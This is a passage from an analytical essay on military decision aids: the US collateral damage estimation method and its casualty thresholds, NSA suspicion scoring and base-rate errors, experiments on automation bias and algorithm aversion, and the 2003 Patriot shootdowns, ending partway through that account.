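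A blob-shaped forecast of a bomb's damage can be more accurate than a circular one because most of the lethal effects occur in the bomb's direction of travel. Planners can therefore spare a school by changing the direction of attack as well as by choosing a smaller bomb. But a map of the damage doesn't show how many people are in the area, or how many of them an army is allowed to kill.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to US forces, sets out how to turn a map of the target area into a numerical estimate of collateral damage. The analyst works through up to five levels. At each of the first four, she draws a line round the target at a set distance, the collateral effects radius, beyond which the Joint Chiefs accept the remaining risk to civilians. If nothing civilian is inside the line, she records the estimate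 as "low" and stops. Otherwise she moves to the next level, where the attackers accept more restrictions on the weapon to shrink the danger area.

1. The analyst confirms that somebody has positively identified the target and that it is a valid military one, and checks whether it also has a civilian use. She then draws a radius wide enough for almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US inventory, and looks inside it for civilian buildings, human shields and chemical hazards.
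2. If the attackers plan to use a guided weapon, she draws the radius for guided weapons in general.
3. She switches to the radius for the particular warhead and fuze setting or, for an unguided bomb, the particular warhead and aircraft.
4. She assumes that the bomb will explode underground or inside the target building, which absorbs the fragments, and looks up how well the neighbouring buildings withstand blast.
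5. If there are still civilian buildings or gathering places inside the line, she estimates how many people will be casualties.

A target with both military and civilian uses always goes to level 5, where the analyst uses this formula:

casualty estimate = (affected area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

Suppose a block of flats beside the target has two floors, each 60 feet by 50, for a total of 6,000 square feet, and half of it lies inside the radius. If the region's occupancy table lists four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the affected half is assumed to hold 12 people. That number is multiplied by a casualty factor, which can be only 1.0 or 0.25. If any part of the block is in the inner half of the radius, the factor is 1.0 and the estimate is 12 casualties. If the block reaches only the outer half, the factor is 0.25 and the estimate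 is three. By day, with one person per 1,000 square feet, the estimates would be three and one, the latter rounded up from 0.75.

The commander then compares the estimate with a threshold in the rules of engagement, officially called the noncombatant and civilian casualty cut-off value. With a threshold of five and a casualty factor of 1.0, a strike on the flats would be within the threshold by day but not at night, so the analyst would record the estimate as "low" and add "Day attack only". If the estimate exceeds the threshold at every time of day, the Secretary of Defense or the President must approve the strike, unless they have delegated that authority. Human Rights Watch reported in 2003 that Donald Rumsfeld, then Defense Secretary, had to personally authorise every target with an estimate of more than thirty civilian casualties. Under the 2015 rules, with a threshold of thirty, planners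 could expect a strike to kill or injure thirty civilians and still record the estimate as "low".

### Physics, assumptions and value choices

Some of these inputs are measurements and others are decisions, though the commander receives them combined in one number.

| Part of the estimate | What it rests on | Kind of input |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of blast and fragments | Weapons tests, combat observations and computer models | Mostly physics |
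| Where the bomb lands | Measured errors, if the guidance works | Physics and assumption |
| People in each building | Local habits by day and night, or direct observation | Mostly assumption |
| Share of them hurt | Fixed at all or a quarter | Assumption |
| Risk allowed at the edge of the radius | A limit in the instruction | Value choice |
| Casualties allowed before a senior official decides | A limit in the rules of engagement | Value choice |

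To allow for error, planners square the bomb's delivery error and the uncertainty about the target's position, add the squares and take the square root. Errors of 6 and 8 metres give a total of 10 metres. For each input, the actual error is within the stated distance 90 per cent of the time, so some bombs will land further away than the total even when everything works.

The radius depends on a decision about how much risk to accept, as well as on physics. At the first three levels, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set it at the distance beyond which a person standing in the open in a summer-weight uniform has less than a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound. If twenty people stood just outside the radius, each with a 9 per cent chance, planners should expect about two serious injuries from a strike they had recorded as "low".

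Analysts make no allowance for malfunctioning weapons, for secondary explosions, or for passing cars and pedestrians they can't reasonably predict. On a busy street, passers-by could be most of the victims. The casualty factor is also crude. Moving the aimpoint by a metre could take the corner of the flats out of the inner half of the radius and cut the estimate from twelve to three, while barely changing the danger to the people inside.

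Analysts also have some discretion when the buildings near a target differ in strength. They may base the radius on the nearest building or the weakest, and the Joint Chiefs acknowledge that using the weakest can produce a higher estimate. The Joint Chiefs require analysts to be consistent and to tell the commander what they assumed, but a planner whose estimate is just above the threshold still has a reason to prefer the lower of two permissible estimates.

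The threshold involves value choices besides how high to set it. It counts deaths and injuries equally, as casualties. It also applies to each target separately. With a threshold of thirty, a commander could approve a hundred strikes expected to cause thirty casualties each, 3,000 in all, without asking the Secretary of Defense about any of them.

Most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction and an earlier edition, *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009). The calculations do not cover this error. An analyst can forecast the blast perfectly and still help to kill a family if the man on the target list was never in the house. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon analyst who used Bugsplat during the invasion of Iraq, travelled there soon after Baghdad fell to see how well the military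 had spared civilians. He says in Mother Jones' *The U.S. Military's Assassination Problem* (2008) that hunting people with a 2,000-pound bomb is "much more difficult" than people realise. The magazine reports that such strikes often missed their intended victims and hit civilians.

### What the law of proportionality asks

International humanitarian law requires an army to cancel or suspend an attack if it expects civilian losses that "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker expects beforehand, so a commander needs some forecast of the harm. Human Rights Watch, which has criticised many air strikes, considers a collateral damage assessment necessary for applying the test properly.

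To turn the proportionality test into a formula, a planner would need the expected civilian harm *H*, the military advantage *A*, and an exchange rate *k* between them. An attack would be excessive if *H* were greater than *kA*. The law doesn't specify *k*, and the casualty estimate covers only part of *H*. Planners have no comparable worksheet for *A*, because the value of destroying a bridge, for example, depends on what the enemy was going to do with it and whether there is another bridge nearby.

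The casualty threshold is not a substitute for *k*, because it doesn't vary with the value of the target. An attack that would injure one civilian to destroy a nearly worthless truck might be excessive, even though it falls far below the threshold. An attack estimated to cause forty civilian casualties might be lawful if it stopped the shelling of a city. Exceeding the threshold changes who has to decide whether to attack, but the Joint Chiefs state that their method does not alter anyone's legal obligations.

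In *Double Elevation* (2020), the legal scholar Ioannis Kalpouzos argues more broadly that the law of war should not be reducible to an algorithm, because it needs situated judgement that includes subjectivity, emotion and imagination. Relying on emotion is risky, since soldiers feel vengeful as well as merciful. But even if emotion is left out, judging proportionality means comparing two things with no common unit, and somebody must decide how much each matters.

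Officers can easily lose sight of this comparison, and the 2015 instruction contains a small example. The Joint Chiefs list five questions that commanders must answer before engaging any target. The fifth asks whether the civilian harm would be excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher level of command. When they return to this question in the appendix on casualty estimates, they quote only the part about higher command. They restate the rule against excessive harm soon afterwards, so it still applies. But an officer can answer the question about higher command from a worksheet in seconds, and she may then feel that she has also dealt with the question about excessive harm. If so, she has let a number replace her own judgement, which is a form of techno-authority.

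### Scoring people for suspicion

In a signature strike, the attackers try to kill people whose behaviour fits a pattern associated with militants, but whose names they don't know. A collateral damage estimate can't show whether those people are in fact militants.

In CASTAC's *Killer Robots*, a post on an anthropology blog, Emery draws partly on leaked slides from the US National Security Agency (NSA) to describe how the NSA and the CIA searched for such patterns in a programme called SKYNET. The NSA collected mobile phone metadata, such as who called whom, when, for how long and from where. Software used the locations to work out people's journeys and daily routines, including who travelled together and who stayed overnight with friends. It flagged people who switched their phones off, treating this as a sign that they were avoiding surveillance. It also flagged people who changed SIM cards,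 whom it could still track by the handset's identifying number. A machine-learning algorithm then rated people on more than 80 properties.

The highest score went to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the long-serving head of Al Jazeera's office in Islamabad. This could have happened because a reporter who covers militants may travel and make calls much as a militant does. The metadata could be accurate and still not show why he travelled.

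How officials used these scores is disputed. Emery presents SKYNET as a basis for drone strikes in Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia, and quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both agencies: "We kill people based on metadata." But Emery also describes the software as a way to identify leads, which an analyst can investigate before anyone acts on them. A high score therefore doesn't establish that the agencies killed someone because of it. Emery's post also doesn't give the number of people the software scored or its rate of false alarms, and the reliability of a flag depends on both.

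Let *N* be the number of people scored, *T* the number of true targets among them, *d* the share of true targets that the system detects and *f* the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Then

share of flagged people who are true targets = *dT* ÷ (*dT* + *f*(*N* − *T*))

If a system screens 1,000,000 people, 100 of them true targets, with a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it flags 90 true targets and about 1,000 other people. Only about 8 per cent of the people it flags are true targets. A seller could still truthfully advertise the system as 99.9 per cent accurate, because it classifies that share of the whole population correctly.

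Better detection would hardly help. Even if the system found all 100 targets, the share of flags that were correct would rise only to about 9 per cent. For nine flags in ten to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. At the original rate, a search of 50 million people would wrongly flag about 50,000.

Officials can also improve the result without changing the software. Suppose they widen the definition of a true target, perhaps to include anyone who regularly helps a militant group, so that 10,000 people in the million now qualify. If the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, 90 per cent of the flags will be correct. The formula doesn't establish whether an army may kill the people who meet the wider definition, many of whom would probably still be civilians under international humanitarian law.

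It matters whether officials treated scores as leads. On the same figures, an analyst who picked someone at random before the search had one chance in 10,000 of finding a target. Among the flagged people she has about one in 12, which makes the list very useful for starting an investigation but far too unreliable to justify a missile strike. Suppose she then checks each person against separate evidence, clearing 95 per cent of the innocent people and confirming 90 per cent of the true targets. She would be left with 81 targets and about 50 innocent people, so more than a third of her list would still be wrong. The second check would probably be less effective if it used the same phone records.

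### Whether calculation replaced judgement

Emery tests his argument on two cases, which his subtitle calls "bugsplat" and "algorithmic assassinations". He is concerned with due care, the principle that soldiers must take active steps to protect civilians, not merely avoid aiming at them. He thinks the United States presents itself as ethical because it kills with advanced technology, and that this image turns the dilemmas of war into quantifiable problems to be solved.

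Suspicion scoring is his stronger case. In the CASTAC post, he argues that killing a combatant is permissible because of something about that person, and that a score replaces the person with a set of correlations. This differs from relying on outward signs such as a uniform, as soldiers have always done, because a soldier wears a uniform to show which side he is on, whereas nobody swaps a SIM card to announce anything. A missile can also hit exactly the phone that analysts selected and still kill the wrong person. Fitzgerald (2025), in *Death by Data*, writes of a "reinvention of accuracy" in the drone programme, and adds that turning people's lives into data favours action and pre-emption.

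Emery's argument fits collateral damage estimation less well. The US military, at least officially, uses this method for drone strikes too. In a letter that Manes (2010) attached to a court declaration, a Defense Department lawyer wrote that the department generally treats weapons fired by drones the same as those fired by other aircraft. The method makes planners look for a smaller warhead, a deeper burst, a different aimpoint or a safer time of day. A planner who moves a strike from night to day because of the worksheet is taking due care, and may well be taking more care than an officer who relied on intuition. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also tell analysts never to present the result as a precise casualty count, and tell commanders to weigh it against other factors.

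Their guidance, however, favours firing. They write that nobody should use the method as the "sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target". If the estimate is low, the methodology "supports engagement" under the conditions the analyst has recorded. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' doctrine centre, similarly presents estimation as a way to support decisions rather than restrict them. Commanders need some freedom to disagree with an estimate, but civilians would gain more if that freedom applied mainly to low estimates.

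### Evidence that the estimates helped

The U.S. Air Force's *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* credits its planners with sparing civilians in the invasion of Iraq. More than 70 per cent of the 21,000 munitions dropped there were precision-guided, compared with about 10 per cent in the 1991 Gulf War. If civilian deaths per bomb fell between the wars, the greater use of precision-guided bombs might explain it, rather than better estimates.

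Officers' complaints are more convincing evidence that vetting restrained the military. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian Killings Would Be Minimal, Defense Officials Say* reported that some Air Force officials privately said vetting slowed strikes in Afghanistan, and that by some reports it made US forces miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. Analysts credited vetting with keeping casualties down. The Project on Defense Alternatives' *Disappearing the Dead* estimated that the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq had killed perhaps 6,000 non-combatants by February 2004. That total casts doubt on claims of low-casualty war, but it covers two whole wars, so it can't show whether planned strikes would have killed more people without casualty estimates. A fair test would compare similar strikes planned with and without estimates, and none of these sources does that.

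A more accurate estimate won't necessarily reduce the total harm either. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reports an argument for recalibrating the method against the actual effects of strikes. Better figures would correct underestimates, but they would also give commanders more freedom to attack where planners have been overestimating casualties. The number of strikes could therefore rise.

The claim that estimates make decisions reviewable has better support. Analysts must record their assumptions in an electronic target folder, so an investigator can later ask who chose the occupancy figure, whether the satellite image was out of date and who approved the result. A commander's unrecorded intuition gives an investigator much less to examine. The record is less detailed when time is short, because a forward observer or aircrew may make the estimate by voice. The Joint Chiefs call this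 a degraded method and say someone should document it for later review.

The method is still in use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) offer a five-day qualification course, including 12 hours of practical exercises, based on a 2024 edition of the instruction. But US doctrine dropped the casualty threshold in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights from 2016 to 2018, told the publication that without a threshold or something like it, commanders have no "forcing mechanism" for discussing how many civilian casualties are acceptable. Her argument is a good reply to the view that numbers always displace moral judgement, because someone had to choose the threshold before a campaign and might have to defend it afterwards.

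## Why people accept a system's recommendation

A casualty estimate or a suspicion score often reaches an officer who already has some view of her own. Psychologists use a ratio called the weight of advice to measure how far a piece of advice changes such a view:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a radar officer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that an approaching contact is hostile. Her software then puts the chance at 90 per cent, and she revises her estimate to 80. She has moved 40 of a possible 50 points, so the weight she gives the advice is 0.8. It would have been 0 if she had stayed at 40, 0.5 if she had moved halfway, to 65, and 1 if she had adopted the software's figure. The ratio is undefined when the advice matches the initial estimate, so it can't be used to study an officer who stops looking because the software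 agrees with her.

A weight of 0.8 may be too high or too low, depending partly on whether the software's evidence is separate from hers, which the 90 per cent figure on the screen does not show. If hostile and harmless contacts are equally common and the two sets of evidence are entirely separate, she should multiply the odds, which are 2 to 3 on her evidence and 9 to 1 on the software's. That gives 6 to 1, or about 86 per cent, so she moved slightly too little. But if the software worked from the same radar track she was looking at, and reads such tracks no better than she does, she moved too far.

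Suppose a system's advice raises an operator's confidence from below 75 per cent to 80 per cent. She will still hold fire if her threshold for firing is 90 per cent, but if it is 75, she will shoot when she would otherwise have waited.

Even a weight of 1 doesn't prove deference, because she might have reached 90 per cent by checking everything herself. To detect deference, experimenters set up cases in which the system is wrong and the participant could find out. Most experimenters ask for a choice rather than a probability, so they count mistakes or changed answers instead of calculating a weight.

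### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An officer makes an error of commission if she fires on an airliner because the software labels it hostile, although other evidence in front of her shows that it isn't. She makes an error of omission if she overlooks an attacking aircraft because the software didn't flag it.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had an automated aid with people who didn't. Skitka describes the set-up in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or their aircraft passed a marked point. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers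 warned them that the aid could be wrong, but said that the gauges and the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3 per cent. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of the aided students followed all six.

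Over all 100 events, the students with the aid averaged 88.67 correct responses and those without it 83.68, according to the NASA report. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that participants without automation outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events the aid got wrong. The aided students got about eleven more responses right on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the other twelve. If they had gone on treating the aid the same way, it would have had to fail on more than about one event in five to do more harm than good. This calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which would make no sense in air defence, where firing one missile at an airliner outweighs any number of correct responses.

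The students thought the aid was fallible, estimating that about 82 per cent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent. But those who felt that it took over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. That feeling is closer to the relief that Anders described than to awe. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) sets out the explanations that Skitka and her colleagues considered. One is that people choose whatever takes the least effort. Another is that they work less hard in a team, even if the other member is a computer, and feel less responsible for a shared task. They may also treat the computer as an authority that is smarter than they are. Only this last explanation amounts to techno-authority in the full sense, and the experiment can't distinguish it from the others because they all predict the same behaviour.

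Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system gave a false alarm of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs to check. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, then wrote on a questionnaire that the warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire. In another study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that professional pilots tended to remember seeing cues that they had expected but that were absent. An operator who tells an investigator why she trusted a system may therefore cite, in good faith, confirming evidence that never existed.

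Skitka tried several remedies in a second experiment, with 144 students. Working in pairs rather than alone made no difference to either kind of error, so an army that requires a second signature on each strike may get less protection than it expects. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either, nor did telling students in training that they must verify. A reminder to look helps only people who weren't looking, and others may see the contrary reading and discount it, or look at it without taking it in. Training that explained the two kinds of error and how to prevent them reduced the number of wrong instructions that students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it did not reduce omissions.

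Holding people accountable has also had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be held accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults, a thousand in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received the opinion of a "team member", which the researchers described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested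 or still being tested. Participants could then change their answer.

They did so 23 per cent of the time. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They theorise that novices distrust AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and experts rely on it about as much as they should.

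The figures rise and then fall, as the theory predicts, but the theory doesn't explain why the experts changed their answers less often than the novices. If the novices' 20 per cent is a sign of aversion, it is odd to treat the experts' 16 per cent as good judgement. Changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice was wrong, and these percentages combine good and bad advice. The figures for the top of the range are also based on few people, since three-quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

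The same survey gives clearer evidence about confidence. Participants followed the adviser less often if they had done well during practice, and more often if the researchers had described it as extensively tested. Human advisers had more influence than machines when both were described as well tested, but less when the machine was described as still undergoing testing and the human as still in training.

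In 2025, three years after that survey, researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 of the original participants, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. To measure errors of commission, the researchers used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the earlier participants in 9.0 per cent, but these trials include those in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the earlier participants, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

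Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice images right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. The adjustment for practice scores should account for some of that difference in skill, but not for other ways in which people who choose a military academy differ from the public. The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's credentials, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still undergoing testing. The public sample hardly distinguished between the two.

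### What makes people rely on a system more

Cummings applied the idea of automation bias to urgent military decisions in a 2004 paper on time-critical decision support. According to Schwarz's *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Cummings thought the bias could be harmless in mundane, repetitive work but could make operators lose track of the situation when lives are at stake.

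*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a later MIT study by Boussemart, Donmez, Cummings and colleagues, asked volunteers to match Tomahawk cruise missiles to missions. The volunteers could work by hand or call up a computer-generated plan, which obeyed all the fixed rules but was usually not the best one. In one scenario they had five minutes. In the other, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving ninety seconds to plan again. Time pressure doubled the odds that volunteers would call for the computer's help, but the analysis included only 16 people, so the true multiple could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 3.4.

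People can ask a computer for help and still question its answer, and with ninety seconds left, asking may be sensible. Scores were not significantly worse in the rushed scenario. The participant with the best score in that scenario relied heavily on the computer's plan, which he considered good enough, but still used his own judgement to change the assignment of a pair of missiles.

In Skitka's first experiment, students with an automated aid were no better at tracking the target and found the session just as difficult, although people often hope that automation will reduce an operator's workload and let her concentrate on what matters. The work of checking a recommendation may affect whether people accept it more than their total workload does. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that users defer more as it becomes harder to check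 an AI recommendation independently. For a targeting officer, checking might mean waiting an hour for another drone.

Expertise only partly protects people from a system's wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy dropped from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, though part of the drop comes from losing helpful advice rather than from following bad advice.

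Bad advice seems to have misled the radiologists far more than the cadets. One likely reason is that a cadet could compare the wing in the picture with a guide, whereas rating a mammogram takes judgement and can't be checked as easily. The radiologists had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces also contribute to automation bias, even among highly trained pilots.

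*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations, although designers often hope they will make users more critical. The effect may depend on whether the explanation gives the user something to check. When software outlines a suspicious area on a scan, for example, a radiologist can look there and disagree. A paragraph of reasons she cannot test makes the recommendation more persuasive without giving her more evidence.

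### Treating the machine as an expert

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman offers an account of why people credit machines with expertise. As Schwarz presents it, people can't see inside each other's heads, so they infer intentions from behaviour, and do the same with a computer whose workings are hidden from them. Once they think of the computer as a single entity rather than a collection of programs and data, they readily suppose that it has reasons for what it does, assuming only that somebody designed it sensibly. The more sophisticated the technology, the more users see it as the expert and themselves as novices.

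This is a good description of anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to things, but it doesn't predict how much the habit affects reliance. Schwarz cites a 2017 master's thesis at Delft as evidence that military personnel think of autonomous weapons as having a mind, but someone could believe a weapon has a mind and trust it less. In the aircraft task, the cadets changed their answers at almost the same rate for an AI adviser as for a human one, so what they had heard about testing seems to have mattered more than whether the adviser was human. However, the researchers had called both advisers team members, so even the AI had a somewhat human role.

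People anthropomorphise language models more readily because the models write fluently and can defend any recommendation in ordinary prose. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly. However, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, notes that a plain-language explanation can help a physician check the reasoning behind a diagnosis.

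Medical researchers have begun to test how far doctors rely on these models. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial designed to measure automation bias among physicians using ChatGPT-4o. The trial compares physicians who receive some erroneous advice with physicians who receive error-free advice. All of them have had training in AI and may ignore the model. This comparison can show how much damage the errors do, but not whether the physicians would have done better without the model. A 2026 trial by Sheikh, Alizai and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, to test a nudge intended to reduce automation bias. Neither design can show whether a hospital or an army should buy the system. That would require adding a group that works unaided and counting the gains as well as the losses, as Skitka's first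 experiment did.

### When people reject good advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. If the model was better than the doctors, they could have gained from relying on it more. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and recent work suggesting larger benefits when doctors are also trained in AI.

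This fits algorithm aversion, though doctors might also fail to benefit because they ask the model the wrong questions. Aversion was clearer in the missile-planning experiment, where some participants refused to use the computer's plan because they didn't know the algorithm, had heard that its solutions were not the best possible, and thought they could do better by hand. The researchers had the impression that the change of orders hurt these participants most. Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the automation but had been under too much pressure to think clearly, so time pressure can also stop people from using a helpful system.

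Kahn and colleagues report that aversion was far more common than automation bias, with cadets rejecting correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. These figures are probably much too high. The paper says the analysis covers trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. The advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted people about half the time. Yet the analysis includes 516 cadet trials and 1,592 public trials, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice (about 520 and 1,580, by my estimate). The totals therefore seem to include many trials in which people gave the right answer and kept it after the AI agreed, which is not aversion. The finding about wrong advice is less affected by this problem, because changing a right answer to a wrong one is a mistake however the trials are counted.

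Even without those percentages, there is enough evidence to say roughly when each tendency appears. People seem most likely to reject an algorithm when using it is optional, when they feel competent doing the job themselves, and when they have heard about its flaws or watched it fail. They are more likely to follow it too readily when its recommendations arrive unrequested during other work, when checking is slow, and when it has usually been right. The same person can do both. For example, an officer might ignore a new targeting tool for months, then accept everything it recommends once operations move too fast for the old method. Militaries have reason to worry about both errors. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification before shooting down an airliner in 1988, while Horowitz and Kahn attribute fatal accidents with the Patriot missile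 system in 2003 partly to an error in an automated aid.

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. But more bias doesn't have to mean more harm. Suppose one system makes 100 wrong recommendations in 1,000 and its operators follow 40 of them. A better system makes ten, but its operators have stopped checking and follow nine. The second group is much more biased but makes fewer than a quarter as many mistakes. This is a strong argument for deferring to reliable systems, provided they stay as reliable as they were when operators learned to trust them. If an enemy finds a way to fool the system, operators who have stopped checking will be slow to notice.

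### How far the laboratory resembles a command post

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, doctors or members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn defend using the public by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, and that there is no reason to expect soldiers to do it differently. The later West Point results weaken that defence, because the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. But cadets are not experienced officers either, and Boussemart and colleagues warn that trained Navy planners might behave differently from their volunteers.

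Studies with real commanders are small. For example, Morrison, Kelly and colleagues worked with eight expert Navy tactical officers while developing a new decision support system. Earlier tests in demanding, realistic scenarios had shown that existing systems served experienced officers poorly and that they sometimes lost track of the situation. This suggests that expertise doesn't protect people from a confusing display, but it doesn't show how often experts would follow a wrong recommendation.

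Laboratory tasks could exaggerate deference, because a student whose mistakes harm nobody has little reason to double-check. They could also understate it, because the systems tested were less reliable than any an army would presumably keep. The aircraft adviser was wrong half the time and the mammogram software in 12 of its last 40 cases. An officer who has seen a thousand correct alerts may be much less watchful than a participant in an hour-long experiment. Participants could also reject advice without explaining themselves to a superior. Kahn and colleagues note that if an army's procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are responsible for the error, which should not be attributed to the operator's psychology.

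The most important difference is that in every experiment here, as in the studies Grove and colleagues pooled, judgements could be checked against a correct answer. The results show that people often let a system settle a factual question they could have checked for themselves. They don't show whether the officer who now thinks a contact is 80 per cent likely to be hostile also stops asking whether that is high enough to justify firing. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of officers the same evidence, labelled "80 per cent hostile" for one group and "recommended target" for the other, and counting how many in each group ask who else might be on board.

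## Air defence and missile warning: when operators followed or overruled the machine

Armed forces have used automated air defences for decades, and a crew's fatal mistake usually leads to an inquiry. The inquiry records show how trained people made decisions in real danger, which the experiments could not. In 2003, US Patriot missile crews acted on false identifications and killed three airmen from their own side. In 1988, the crew of an American cruiser shot down an airliner while their equipment correctly displayed its altitude. American officers rejected warnings of a nuclear attack in 1979, as did Soviet officers in 1983.

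### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise it to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems as a US Army psychologist. He traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an early 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more cluttered and misidentification is more likely. Automation is still clearly useful there because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of the response.

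Shortly before three in the morning local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot system displayed a British Tornado descending to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The crew saw the missile symbol coming directly towards them. The system sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge and got no reply.

The crew knew little beyond what was on the screen. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), their communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for an IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Army had trained them "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system",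 and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The British board of inquiry found many contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on types found worldwide rather than the known threat from Iraq, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's IFF had a fault that its crew didn't know about, probably a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The board also thought that if the Patriot crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. US Central Command's investigation, reported in *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, and found no negligence.

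This is consistent with undue trust in automation, though the crew had few ways to check the machine. MIT Technology Review describes how Patriot displays its computers' conclusions as icons. An icon shows an object's category but not how narrowly the object qualified for it. The rules allowed the crew to fire at an anti-radiation missile in self-defence, so once they accepted the mistaken classification, they had hardly anything left to decide before using lethal force.

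Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". This was meant to give people a second look before firing. On 2 April, a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 back to his aircraft carrier.

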